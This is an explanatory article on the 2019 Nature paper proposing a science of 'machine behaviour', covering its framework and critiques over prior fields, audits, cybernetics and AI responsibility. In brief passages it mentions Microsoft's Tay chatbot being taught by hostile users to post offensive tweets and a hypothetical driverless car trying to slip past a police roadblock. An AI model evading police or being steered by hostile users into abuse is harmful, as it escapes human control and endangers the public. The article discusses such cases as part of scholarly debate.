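# Criticisms and reception of the "Machine behaviour" proposal

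## What the 2019 paper proposed

Machine behaviour is the empirical study of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, alone, together and among people. In an April 2019 paper in *Nature*, 23 researchers called for a scientific field of that name, with a framework taken from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Journalists mostly liked the idea, but some scholars objected that such research already existed under other names, or that talk of machines "behaving" draws attention away from the people and companies who build them. Whether either objection holds depends on what the paper said, and press accounts did not always match it.

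### Authors and origin

*Machine behaviour* has 23 authors, led by Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and Nick Obradovich, all of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These three conceived the idea, made the figures and wrote the draft, and the other twenty contributed material and edited. The group included computer scientists, roboticists, economists, political scientists, a psychologist, an anthropologist and Iain Couzin, a biologist who studies animal collectives. Three worked for technology companies: Hugo Larochelle at Google Brain, Isabel Kloumann at Facebook AI and Ece Kamar at Microsoft Research. Larochelle told Farrow (*Understanding machine behaviour*, 2019) that Rahwan had approached him to cover the computer science and machine learning, as part of a plan to bring together different views of AI.

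Rahwan traces the idea to an afternoon in October 2017, when he and Cebrian sat in Harvard Yard trying to describe their mixed brand of research. In Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls wondering why Couzin, a friend, wasn't studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied AI algorithms. He said the group had labelled a field more than invented one, and that the label would lend it legitimacy, because people take economists and psychologists seriously when they study humans but might think it less important to study the machines among them. He said that having co-authors "of high stature" would also help the field gain legitimacy.

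Rahwan and Cebrian first made the argument publicly in a 2018 *Nautilus* essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*. They opened by imagining that only physiologists studied human behaviour, from the workings of the body to the stock market, and argued that the study of AI was in roughly that state. Much of the essay's wording went into the *Nature* paper, but the treatment of mechanism changed. In the essay, the new discipline would observe and experiment on machines "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms", much as a student of animal behaviour can leave biochemistry aside. In the *Nature* paper, Rahwan and colleagues describe ethology as a science that combines physiology and biochemistry with ecology and evolution, and they make mechanism one of their four main questions.

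### The gap

Rahwan and colleagues start from the observation that the people who study AI systems are "predominantly the same scientists who have created the agents themselves". These scientists mostly want to know whether a system does its intended job, such as classifying documents accurately, driving through bad weather or winning a game. Computer scientists and engineers rarely receive formal training in experimental methodology, sampling or causal inference from observational data, let alone social theory. Behavioural scientists often have that training but are less able to judge whether an AI technique suits its problem, so Rahwan and colleagues wanted the two groups to work together.

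David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist and co-author, told Burrows (2019, *Machine behavior*) that another reason to separate those who build systems from those who study their use is that outsiders bring an independent view of which hypotheses to test. He added that systems can behave very differently in public than in the lab. His example was Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets after hostile users taught it to.

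Another co-author, the political scientist David Lazer, described how a system can work as designed and still do harm. In Northeastern University's *Researchers from Northeastern, MIT, Facebook, Google, Microsoft make a case …*, he imagines a search engine that ranks results purely by popularity. Someone sets up a network of servers to click repeatedly on a page claiming that ground-up peach pits cure cancer, which moves the page up the rankings. People who search for cancer cures still get results about cancer cures, as the designers intended, but some of them may grind up peach pits instead of seeing an oncologist.

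In *Is a Robot just another "Animal"?*, Bonnefon (2019), one of the proposal's co-authors, explains why reading a machine's code is not enough. The code may be a trade secret, so outsiders can only watch what the machine does and measure the consequences. If the code is available, the machine may still be learning, so its behaviour changes in ways nobody can fully predict and researchers have to keep observing it. Even when the code is enough to predict the machine's behaviour, it is not enough to predict how people will respond or how their responses will change the machine. Bonnefon argues that researchers need experiments to find this out.

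### What counts as a machine with behaviour

Rahwan and colleagues define machine behaviour as "the scientific study of behaviour exhibited by intelligent machines". The field would treat these machines not as pieces of engineering but as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology", a phrase at the centre of much of the later dispute. An earlier manuscript had "a new class of actors" and "a new interdisciplinary field". The printed introduction drops "new" both times, though the phrase "a new interdisciplinary field" remains in the closing section. In *Studying the behavior of AI*, the MIT Media Lab announcement released with the paper, Rahwan wants scientists to look at machines "not solely" as products of engineering but "additionally" as a new class of actors. This is milder than the printed introduction because it keeps the engineering view, but bolder because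 it calls the class new.

The word "intelligent" barely limits what the field covers. Rahwan and colleagues say that they use "AI agents" liberally, for both complex and simple algorithms that make decisions. The term includes algorithms for credit scoring, parole recommendations, online pricing and dating matches, as well as driverless cars and autonomous weapons. When Quanta Magazine asked whether a washing machine has behaviour, Rahwan answered that it does, but of an uninteresting kind, because its design lets engineers predict nearly everything it will do, including malfunctions. The working criterion is therefore behaviour that one cannot fully derive from the design. A crude program that only reposts messages is a better subject than a washing machine because, although it isn't intelligent in any strong sense, its effects are hard to foresee once it interacts with people and other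 programs.

### Tinbergen's four questions

The framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of an animal's behaviour must cover the mechanism that produces it, its development in the individual, its function, and its evolutionary history. These explanations complement one another. For example, a bird sings as it does both because it learned the song and because of its species' past. Mechanism and development concern how an animal comes to act in some way, while function and evolution concern why the behaviour exists.

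Rahwan and colleagues apply all four to machines. An algorithm that ranks news or posts on a social media site to maximise engagement (clicks, comments, time spent) illustrates each one. They discuss this case only under function, but their general definitions of the other three also apply to it.

A researcher studying mechanism would ask which signals about the reader and the article the algorithm takes in, how it turns them into an order on the page, and what in the surroundings triggers one order over another. These questions are hard to answer. In the MIT Media Lab's announcement, Obradovich describes a neural network that recommends a piece from a gardening magazine to someone who doesn't garden. He says the engineer who designed the algorithm could not fully explain what caused the recommendation.

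Development is about how a particular system acquired its behaviour. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, and they may upgrade it after release. The system also learns from experience. The paper's example is a product recommender, which keeps adjusting to customers' choices. A news feed would similarly adjust to what its readers click.

For an animal, function means the contribution of a behaviour to survival and reproduction. For a machine, Rahwan and colleagues take it to mean what the behaviour does for some human party, such that the machine stays in use and others copy it. Their example is a site that maximises engagement. This may lead to filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what suits their existing views, and filter bubbles may increase political polarisation. Without careful moderation, maximising engagement could also help fake news to spread. But a site that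 stops doing it may do worse than its competitors, or go out of business, so the behaviour persists despite its side effects. Rahwan and colleagues hedge nearly every step of this argument with "may" or "could". It illustrates the kind of explanation they want, and they present no test of it.

The evolutionary question concerns the whole lineage of such systems. Developers reuse old components in new settings, rivals copy what works, and a feature can survive because it contributed to an early success. If click-counting worked well in the first ranking systems, later ones might still use it for that reason alone. "Machine behaviour" cautions that machines do not evolve as animals do. Algorithms have a designer with an objective, a software update can spread one change to millions of copies at once, and patents or privacy law can stop a trait from spreading.

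Asking all four questions, about mechanism, development, function and evolution, changes what one might do about a bad feed. An engineer can change the ranking formula, which is part of the feed's mechanism. But if the problem is the feed's function, a gentler formula may lose to a competitor's, and the solution has to change the incentives. Rahwan and colleagues note that computer scientists had made substantial progress on mechanism and development, and that function and evolution had received less emphasis. Those two questions also involve companies and markets most directly, which is relevant to the criticism that the proposal leaves them out.

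### Three scales and three methods

Each question can apply to a single machine, to a collective of machines, or to humans and machines together. Studies of single machines either compare one system with itself under different conditions or compare several systems under the same condition. A researcher might, for example, give one news-ranking algorithm several different reading histories, or give the same reading history to the feeds of rival platforms.

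Rahwan and colleagues' standard examples of collective machine behaviour are bots that edit Wikipedia and trading programs that react to each other faster than any human trader can. Flash crashes, sudden market collapses that no one designed, arise from interactions between trading programs, so studying each program alone would not reveal them.

*Machine behaviour* ranks the mixed scale among the most difficult and most important. In a news feed, readers' choices train the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what they can choose from next, so neither can be understood without the other. Researchers, including some of the co-authors, had already begun laboratory work in this area. One experiment found that adding simple bots to a group of human players could improve the players' coordination. In another, an algorithm that could signal its intentions through threats and offers cooperated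 with people as much as people did with each other. *How do machines think?* (Ball 2019) adds that the algorithm managed this only by being more threatening than people are. Rahwan wondered to Ball whether people who get used to vindictive machines would start to treat each other differently, and said "We have no clue."

"Randomized experiments, observational inference and population-based descriptive statistics" must be central to the field, according to Rahwan and colleagues. In a randomised experiment, chance decides which users or test accounts get which treatment, so a later difference between the groups suggests that the treatment caused it. Observational inference tries to reach causal conclusions from events that no researcher arranged, such as a platform's change to its ranking. Descriptive statistics over a population can reveal patterns that no single case shows. Rahwan illustrated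 this for Quanta Magazine with a hypothetical in which driverless cars have eliminated about 90% of fatal accidents, but in the accidents that remain, one maker's cars kill far fewer passengers and twice as many pedestrians. Every car might meet its benchmarks, and the trade-off would appear only in the totals. Rahwan said an economist could find it without knowing anything about the engineering.

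All three methods belong to the quantitative behavioural sciences. Interviews, fieldwork inside companies and archival history are not on the list.

Rahwan and colleagues end by cautioning that studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that it has independent agency or moral responsibility, that training data still matter, and that researchers should avoid treating machines too much like people or animals. They also warn that work across disciplines is hard, that experiments on live systems can harm ordinary users, and that reverse-engineering a platform may break its terms of service and perhaps the law.

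### The welcome

Early coverage was warm. In *AI researchers want to study AI the same way social scientists study humans*, a report for *MIT Technology Review*, Hao presented the proposal as a way around the familiar worry that nobody can explain what goes on inside an AI system. Perhaps nobody needs to, she suggested, because scientists have long studied living things as black boxes. Obradovich made the same point to her. JPT's *Researchers Want To Study AI the Same Way Social Scientists Study Humans* repeated the opening of her report for an audience of petroleum engineers. But Hao's summary fits the *Nautilus* essay better than the *Nature* text, which calls for continued work on interpretability, the effort to explain a model's inner workings.

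Other outlets also approved. Futurism found Rahwan's *New Scientist* interview about studying algorithms "in the wild" compelling. Strategic Finance's *Understanding machine behavior* took the list of 23 names as a measure of the initiative's likely success, which is close to the effect Rahwan had hoped for. By December 2019, Ball was calling machine behaviour "the next frontier" in AI, and Rahwan was describing the paper as "a call to arms". Giacomo Bagarella, in an essay for Gizmodo Australia, welcomed it as a "manifesto", but he also phoned scholars outside the group and printed their doubts.

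Some of this enthusiasm should be discounted, because a good share of the early publicity came from the authors' own institutions: the MIT Media Lab, Northeastern, Harvard, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and France's national research centre, the CNRS, which published Bonnefon's piece. Joi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, was praising his own laboratory's programme when he said in its announcement that he was excited to see so many others endorse "this approach".

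Researchers who had no part in the paper welcomed it, mostly in Twitter posts of a line or two. In posts collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, the neuroscientist Geraint Rees called the idea "absolutely fascinating and thought provoking", and the AI researcher Adam Santoro called the paper a "great piece" on something he had advocated since entering the field. Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, linked it to her group's research on transparent moral limits for AI. Most of the other entries are retweets, many of announcements by *Nature* or the authors, and they show how widely the paper was shared more than how many people agreed with it. A handful of the posts are complaints.

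## The charge that the field already existed

In one of the complaints on Twitter, Ruairi Glynn, who works on interactive architecture at University College London, wrote that leading scientists in AI and robotics had described "Cybernetics in all but name" and called it an essential new field. At least five people shared the tweet, according to Altmetric. On 26 April 2019, two days after the paper came out, the sociologist Mark Carrigan objected in *The birth of machinology* that it left no room for interpreting AI systems or people's responses to them. Carrigan also suspected that its authors regarded human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, as a separate endeavour. Lindgren and Holmström (2020) made a milder and more general complaint in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. They were surprised that many technology-focused AI researchers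 "tend to ignore decades of social science technology research", but did not aim this at Rahwan and colleagues, whose diagnosis they accepted.

These criticisms need different evidence, even though they can all sound like the claim that the proposal is nothing new. Other researchers may already have been doing the work even if cybernetics is a poor comparison. The complaint about interpretation isn't really about novelty, since a completely new field could also omit interviews and fieldwork.

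The tweets show that the objection occurred to people straight away, but they are weak evidence of what scholars in general thought. Most have no name attached. One calls the authors "self-described founders" of "behaviourology", and another says the field is "likely to be bogus" unless it is something more like the study of complex systems.

### Research on algorithms before 2019

Social scientists had been studying algorithms for some years. Many of them came from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make, use and give authority to science and technology. Others called their work critical algorithm studies and examined algorithms as products of institutions, labour and power.

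Kitchin (2014), in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, listed four things that make algorithms hard to study: companies keep them secret, they are intertwined with hundreds of others in larger systems, they keep changing because programmers revise them and they react to users, and their effects are hard to foresee. Four and a half years later, Rahwan and colleagues gave much the same reasons for needing a new science.

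Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth in Ireland, described six ways to study algorithms. Researchers can read the code and trace how it changed between versions, or write an algorithm themselves and record the choices involved. If the code is secret, they can feed the system chosen inputs and compare the outputs, for example by sending dummy shoppers to an online store to see whether prices vary. They can also interview designers or join a programming team, study the laws, money and institutions around a system, or watch what the algorithm does where people use it. Kitchin thought that testing inputs and outputs gives only "fuzzy glimpses" of how a system works and leaves researchers guessing at its designers' intentions. To learn about intentions, he recommended interviews and ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people under study.

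Kitchin drew heavily on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who had complained in 2013 that computer science texts leave an algorithm's applications and effects "strictly out of frame". Seaver also objected to treating an algorithm as a single thing with a single logic, because the systems that matter are "made, maintained, and revised by many people with different goals at different times". Even someone with full access to the code may therefore not learn why it is the way it is. For instance, an engineer at a music service might tune a playlist generator by ear, then pass it to teammates, the rest of the company and a sample of users, any of whom can prompt changes. A researcher who looked only at the playlists would miss the part these people played.

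This work overlaps with machine behaviour but isn't the same. Kitchin himself wrote in 2014 that there had been little empirical research on algorithms. He found two ethnographies of programmers insightful, but noted that neither examined the details of the algorithms.

By 2019 there was much more such work. In an August editorial that year, *How should we theorize algorithms?*, Lee and Björklund Larsen found a "bounty of approaches" and related them to classic positions in STS. One of their examples is Philip Roscoe's study of a British algorithm for kidney transplants. Hospital staff can game the algorithm for a patient they consider worthy or use it to avoid making a life-or-death decision themselves, and an experiment on the algorithm alone would reveal neither practice.

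### Audits

The claim that others were already doing the work is strongest for algorithm audits. Auditors feed a system controlled inputs and examine its outputs, often without access to the code. Rahwan and colleagues describe the study of individual machines in nearly the same way.

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) is a well-known early audit. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, had searched for her own name and seen an ad suggesting that she had an arrest record, though the company behind the ad had no such record for her. To test whether this was part of a pattern, she took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She then found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names.

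Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, Sweeney searched for every name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's cookies before each search so that earlier searches would not affect later ones. Several companies advertised public records, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". On Reuters.com, the word appeared in 60% of the company's ads for black-identifying names and 48% of its ads for white-identifying names. If names made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. On Google.com, 92% of the company's ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-identifying names, though the 80% figure is based on only 66 ads.

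Sweeney could show the pattern but not who was responsible for it. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, whatever the first name. If so, the difference may have come from Google's system or from the habits of the readers whose clicks it learned from. Sweeney also anticipated the 2019 call for disciplines to work together, describing ad delivery as a "socio-technical construct" whose study "requires blending sociology and computer science".

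*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use, 33 of them from 2012 to 2018. Researchers had already tested online prices, search results, job sites and facial analysis software. But 22 of those 33 appeared in 2017 or 2018, so auditing was itself quite a young field and was growing quickly before anyone proposed a new name for it.

### Whom the paper cites

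Rahwan and colleagues knew about audits. One of the 23 authors, Alan Mislove, had co-written an audit of pricing algorithms on Amazon. The paper's 145 references include that audit, Sweeney's study, tests of bias on freelance job sites and in facial analysis, and ProPublica's investigation of software for predicting reoffending. They cite four of the twelve discrimination audits from before 2019 in Bandy's review, which is a fair sample for a review article as broad as theirs.

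STS gets much less attention. Rahwan and colleagues mention "science, technology and society", another expansion of the initials, once, in a list of fields whose scholars are "raising the alarm" about the unintended effects of AI. The list also includes HCI. They cite four works in support: Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, an open letter about autonomous weapons, a test of software for predicting reoffending, and a study of how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. The last is HCI research, and none is a work of STS.

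The reference list omits the names an STS scholar would look for first. It has nothing by Lucy Suchman, who was writing about the social context of computer use in 1987, or by Bruno Latour, who wrote about people delegating "values, duties, and ethics" to machines. It also omits Seaver, Kitchin and Tarleton Gillespie, whose essay "The Relevance of Algorithms" had about 1,500 citations by August 2020, according to Bandy. Rahwan and colleagues cite audit results but not Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who wrote what Bandy considers the first overview of auditing methods.

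There are exceptions. "Machine behaviour" cites an article on big data and politics by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, and the 2016 AI Now report on the social and economic effects of AI. But the AI Now report is the only reference for the statement that "many separate fields of academic inquiry" had produced important insights, which is a broad claim to support with one report. Lack of space does not fully explain the omissions, because the reference list includes two papers on the four-colour theorem in mathematics and one on the personality of robot vacuum cleaners.

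The reference list of "Machine behaviour" can't show whether earlier researchers had already done the work it proposed. Algorithm auditors largely had done that work. Scholars in science and technology studies had reached much of the same diagnosis and had studied the people around algorithms, but they had mostly not run the controlled experiments that Rahwan and colleagues wanted. For these scholars, the better complaint is that the paper didn't give them credit and left out ideas of theirs that might have changed the proposal.

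Some social scientists thought their own disciplines were partly to blame. Lindgren and Holmström, both at Umeå University in Sweden, worried that social scientists had been "slow starters" on AI, leaving people without the right expertise to take on social questions. They wanted a social science of AI with its own questions, drawing on the STS and HCI literature that Rahwan and colleagues had passed over. On Twitter, one unsigned post told social scientists not to feel underqualified for AI research. Another, in Portuguese, joked that Brazil's persecuted social scientists now had somewhere to run.

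### Cybernetics

Glynn's objection concerns a much older field, cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in both animals and machines. One of its founding papers was "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that early work in the field concentrated on "man-machine" systems and on similarities between computers and the brain.

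The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby compared an animal that keeps its body temperature steady with a machine that keeps certain "essential variables" within a range. When one of these drifts out of range, the machine randomly changes whatever else it can control until the value returns. Berrisford explains in *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* that Ashby defined a system by how it behaves over time rather than what it is made of. This definition is similar to the idea that researchers can learn about an AI system by watching it.

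Neither Wiener nor Ashby is among the 145 references, but Rahwan and colleagues do cite other precursors. They open with a quotation from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who had asked in 1969 whether there could be a science of artificial things. Their second reference is a 1981 lecture by the computer scientist Robin Milner with "machine-behaviour" in its title. Harvard (2019) described the team as renewing Simon's call after 50 years. Holme (2021), in *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon*, called the paper "brilliant" but thought Simon must have written something more apt than the opening quotation, and questioned the paper's interpretation of the word "artificial" in Simon's title.

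Glynn was right about the family resemblance, but I'd be wary of "in all but name" as a description of the whole proposal.

Cyberneticians looked for principles that would hold for any self-regulating system, whereas Rahwan and colleagues mostly want data about particular systems that companies and governments use.

Machine behaviour covers everything from credit scoring to drones, and a field that broad could be absorbed into other fields, a risk Glynn's tweet doesn't spell out. The notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996) describes cybernetics as a science that seems to have "dissolved into the others". People did good work under that name, but as a general study of machines it became indistinguishable from the mathematics of dynamics or computation.

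### Interpretation and the place of social research

Carrigan's notes are mostly a neutral summary, with two sentences of criticism. The first concerns the passage where Rahwan and colleagues put quantitative methods at the centre of the field. Carrigan saw no room there for studying how people interpret AI systems and respond to them, and thought "a broader methodological repertoire" could be valuable. Ethnography is an obvious candidate, though he did not mention it.

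"No room" is a little strong. Methods can be central without being the only ones, and the same passage welcomes "alternative conceptual frameworks" from outside computer science. But Rahwan and colleagues never say what interviews or fieldwork would contribute.

A diagram in the paper supports the same reading. It places machine behaviour where the engineering of AI meets the scientific study of behaviour, and shows the fields that study the impact of technology separately. Machine behaviour provides those fields with "quantitative evidence", and they provide scientific questions and engineering practices in return. The diagram doesn't name STS, but STS would presumably belong among the impact fields. Its scholars could then suggest what to investigate and use the results, but the evidence about the machines would come from somewhere else. Seaver and Kitchin, however, argued that fieldwork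 among programmers is itself evidence about how an algorithm works.

This omission is a problem for the paper's own framework. To answer its evolutionary question, a researcher has to explain why a feature survived several generations of a product, which would probably require old documents and the memories of the people who kept the feature. Rahwan and colleagues also want to know how engineering shapes behaviour, and they suggest altering the parameters of the engineering process to see what changes. This method can show what a design choice does, but not why a company made it.

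Carrigan's second criticism was that "Machine behaviour" cites work from 2018 to say that laboratory research on humans and machines has begun. The sentence cites two experiments, from 2017 and 2018, and some of the paper's co-authors had worked on both. "Begun" is an odd word for a subject that HCI researchers had studied since the 1980s. However, the reference list includes papers from HCI conferences, so "Machine behaviour" did not overlook the field altogether.

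### The reply

The MIT Media Lab's announcement of the paper had already addressed this charge, saying that the aim was to "unite scholars studying machine behavior under a single banner" rather than to create a field from scratch. It gave Tinbergen's 1963 paper as a precedent. The comparison is stronger than the announcement suggests, because Tinbergen was also organising a field that already existed. In Information Age's *It's time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper*, Obradovich similarly said that the group wanted to see whether researchers could apply the existing tools of the behavioural sciences to machines.

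This is a good answer for audits, since auditors are plainly among the scholars the authors wanted to unite. It is less convincing for STS, because the announcement's examples of researchers working in silos are labour economists and political scientists, and none of the 23 authors lists an STS department. The reply also concedes Glynn's point that the idea had a past, but does not mention cybernetics. It does not address Carrigan's complaint about interpretation, because a banner can unite people and still favour some of their methods over others. Rahwan also weakened the reply by calling for "a new field of scientific study" in the same announcement.

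Bandy's review shows how the label could be used in practice. Bandy took the notion of "problematic machine behavior" from Rahwan and colleagues and applied it to audits, most of which appeared before their paper or in the same year. He found them partly by searching for studies that cited Sandvig, Gillespie or Kitchin, so the new name was quite compatible with the older literature. But he excluded nine studies of how people experience algorithms, including an interview study about an algorithm that scores neighbourhoods for walkability, on the grounds that these concerned "human behavior, not machine behavior". He also excluded five histories of how a system came to be built. Bandy considered many of the excluded papers important, and a review of audits needs limits, but they include the kind of research that Carrigan had found missing from the original proposal.

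## The dispute over treating AI systems as actors

Scholars who wanted more credit or more fieldwork could still accept most of the 2019 proposal. Others objected to its central idea, that an AI system is an "actor". The authors and their universities worded this claim in several ways, and some are more open to objection than others.

### The wordings

Rahwan and colleagues write in *Nature* that the field studies intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors". Because the sentence describes the field's concerns, one can read it as a choice of perspective, just as a labour economist can study nurses as wage earners without denying that they look after patients. But one can also read it as a claim that the machines are no longer artefacts.

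In their publicity for the paper, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard kept the engineering view by writing that AI systems should be seen "not solely" as engineered objects. The University of Konstanz, where Couzin works, dropped the qualifier and wrote in *Machine Behaviour unveiled in Nature* that AI systems "should no longer be viewed as human-made objects". Taken literally, this is false, and it contradicts the paper, in which Rahwan and his co-authors write that algorithms "have a designer with an objective in the background".

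In the Media Lab's announcement, however, Rahwan also speaks of "the rise of machines with agency", which make decisions autonomously, a claim the authors avoid in *Nature*. The announcement is therefore more open than the paper to criticism for attributing agency to machines. The Konstanz notice is the most open to the criticism that the machines' makers have been left out.

### Who answers for the harm

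The objection about responsibility is that if scientists call an AI system an actor, the public will tend to blame the system for harms, because people usually hold actors responsible for what they do. On this view, blaming a system has no effect, since nobody can usefully sue or shame it, and the companies that built and deployed it escape some of the scrutiny they deserve. Nobody seems to have published this argument at length against "Machine behaviour" (2019), though the paper anticipates it.

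Rahwan and colleagues answer that studying how dogs behave is useful for predicting bites, even though the law holds the owner responsible when a dog bites someone. They write that a machine's human stakeholders are likewise "ultimately responsible for any harm their deployment might cause".

Studying a system's behaviour does not logically commit anyone to blaming it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) likewise states that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans". But the objection is about how people react when a system is called an actor, and logic can't settle that. The available evidence slightly favours the proposal. The 2023 paper cites a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba in which respondents tended to place moral responsibility for fictional AI robots on the developers. However, the survey did not cover real systems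 and, as described, did not test whether calling a robot an actor changes the answer.

When one company both designs and owns an AI system, the case for holding it responsible is stronger than the dog comparison suggests. The comparison leaves out most of the reasons, because a dog's owner usually didn't design the dog. If the owner had designed it, chosen its temperament, sold thousands of copies, and could change its habits overnight with a software update, people would ask about more than whether the owner kept it on a lead. They would also ask why anyone made a dog that bites, whether tests had shown that it would, and what the owner gained from it, and they couldn't learn any of this by watching the dog.

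The comparison with dogs may assign responsibility to the wrong party when an AI system's designer and owner are different. If a hospital buys a faulty diagnostic system, the rule for dogs makes the hospital responsible, although the fault may be the vendor's. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people usually hold the operator of a tool responsible if it works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer if it doesn't. But an autonomous system may have no operator. The paper's example, which is already technically possible, is an AI that controls its own bank accounts and trades stocks from them without human confirmation. If nobody can identify the AI's owner, then, as with a stray dog, there is no known owner to hold responsible.

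*Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility for an AI agent's actions should lie with its owner, the user who triggered them or the organisation that deployed it. Agents can also trigger one another, which spreads responsibility over several owners, users and designers. Rahwan and his co-authors apply to AI agents the answer that legislators and judges settled on long ago for dogs, although there is no agreement yet on who an AI agent's owner is.

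The objection is strongest against the Konstanz wording, because an object that no human made has no maker to hold responsible. It has little force against the wording "not solely".

### Three times as many cyclists

An example in the MIT Media Lab announcement shows both the value and the limits of observing a machine's behaviour. A hypothetical self-driving car is sold as the safest on the market. When a big truck pulls up on its left, the car moves three inches to the right, staying within its lane. Occasionally a cyclist is coming up on the right at that moment and is killed. Rahwan suggests that over a million rides, the car might kill three times as many cyclists as another model.

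If the three-inch rule was written into the code and not learned from data, an engineer who read the code might find it and would probably approve of it. But the code doesn't show how often a truck is on the left while a cyclist is on the right. That depends on streets, traffic and how people cycle, so someone has to observe traffic and count the cases.

Researchers also have to count deaths for a long time. Suppose each model drives a million rides, and the first kills three cyclists while the second kills one. If the two were equally dangerous, the first would still account for at least three of the four deaths nearly a third of the time by chance. With thirty deaths against ten, a split that lopsided would happen only about once in a thousand times. Researchers would also have to check that the first model wasn't driving in cities with more cyclists. To show that the three-inch shift caused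 the difference, they would need to switch it off, in simulation or in some of the cars, and count again.

No count of deaths can show who chose the trade-off between passengers and cyclists, or whether anyone did. The engineers may never have thought about cyclists, or they may have seen the deaths in simulation and accepted them because passengers, not cyclists, buy the cars. Rahwan and colleagues note that, without regulation, driverless cars that don't put their own passengers first may sell worse. That incentive is only a reason to suspect a decision, and evidence of one would come from test reports, emails and engineers willing to talk. The distinction matters because a company that accepted the deaths would have knowingly moved a risk onto strangers, rather than just been careless. Rahwan's question about the car, "safe for whom?", is about a choice that somebody has to program.

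Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Rahwan wanted this kind of population statistic, although this one comes from the company whose cars it describes. Answering "safe for whom?" also requires separate figures for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, rather than a single figure for all injury crashes.

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. If a driverless car tried to get around a police roadblock and hit nothing, no count of crashes would include the incident, however many miles the count covered. Trying to slip past the police sounds a lot like animal behaviour, but if a regulator then banned such cars from freeways, the ban would fall on a company. If that company had developed the driving system and also ran the fleet, it would be like a dog owner who had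 designed the dog, and describing what the car did would not shield anyone from responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer, owner and operator are three different firms.

### Data and the people behind it

Rahwan and colleagues raise another objection themselves, noting that some commentators might think that treating AI systems as agents "occludes the focus on the underlying data". A trained system behaves as it does largely because of what people wrote, labelled or clicked. The objection is that calling the system an actor places the source of its behaviour inside the machine, so researchers will examine the machine and neglect where its data came from and whose work produced it.

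"Machine behaviour" replies that no agent's behaviour can be fully separated from the environment in which the agent developed, and that researchers should therefore study how a machine's behaviour changes with its data, much as political scientists compare behaviour across demographic groups and institutions. For example, researchers could take an algorithm that scores the risk of reoffending and test it on people very unlike those in its training data.

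Treating training data as part of an algorithm's environment is a good answer to the worry that researchers will overlook data as a cause. Someone who trains the same algorithm on two datasets can see what difference the data make. But "environment" is an odd word for a training set, because a company chooses it, unlike a wild bird's forest. "Machine behaviour" itself elsewhere calls the choice of training data a human decision. It gives labour much less attention, mentioning in passing that people label datasets by hand and otherwise discussing work mainly as something that machines may assist or replace.

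Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, focus on these missing people. They do not cite the 2019 paper, but their argument bears on it. They think it is a mistake to view large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, primarily as intelligent agents, and compare them instead to markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail, and a large model does something similar to what people have written. Tens of thousands of workers also rate the models' outputs. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the raters.

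Farrell and Shalizi take this further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argue that users have the illusion of interacting with just a machine, when the model connects them to the people who wrote the texts in its training data.

This version of the objection applies even to the Media Lab's mild wording. Calling AI systems "products of engineering" credits the engineers, but it leaves out the letter writers and the raters, just as calling them "actors" does.

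Researchers can still study how large models behave. Markets are human arrangements too, and economists study their crashes without supposing that a market wants anything. Farrell and colleagues also rely on the claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. That claim looks weaker now that such models carry out long tasks through software tools. The point about the cover letter doesn't depend on it, since a much more capable model would still have learned from other people's letters.

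Both groups draw on the same book by Herbert Simon. Rahwan's group took from it the idea of a science of artificial things, while Farrell's group took the idea that social institutions are also artificial systems. This leads Farrell's group to ask who gains, and they worry that concentrated ownership of large models will let the owners keep the benefits at the expense of the people whose writing the models depend on.

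### Behaviourism

The charge of behaviourism is the least documented. It comes from Luke Stark, a scholar of the social effects of computing, who posted on Twitter what looks like a mock recipe for the paper. Only the beginning survives, in a retweet collected by Altmetric. The first step is to forget, ignore or "tacitly embrace" computer science's "history of using behaviorism to model human behavior". The second step is cut off mid-word, at "Redef…".

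Behaviourists explained what people and animals do by stimuli and responses, and dismissed the mind as irrelevant. Culture Digitally's *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* (2020) traces the backlash, which peaked with Noam Chomsky's attack on B. F. Skinner's account of language. By the 1960s cognitive science had taken over, and its followers saw the mind as a system that processes information, like a computer program. Judging by this history, the argument may be that a science that only watched the inputs and outputs of programs would repeat an approach psychologists had abandoned, even though programs had helped them abandon it.

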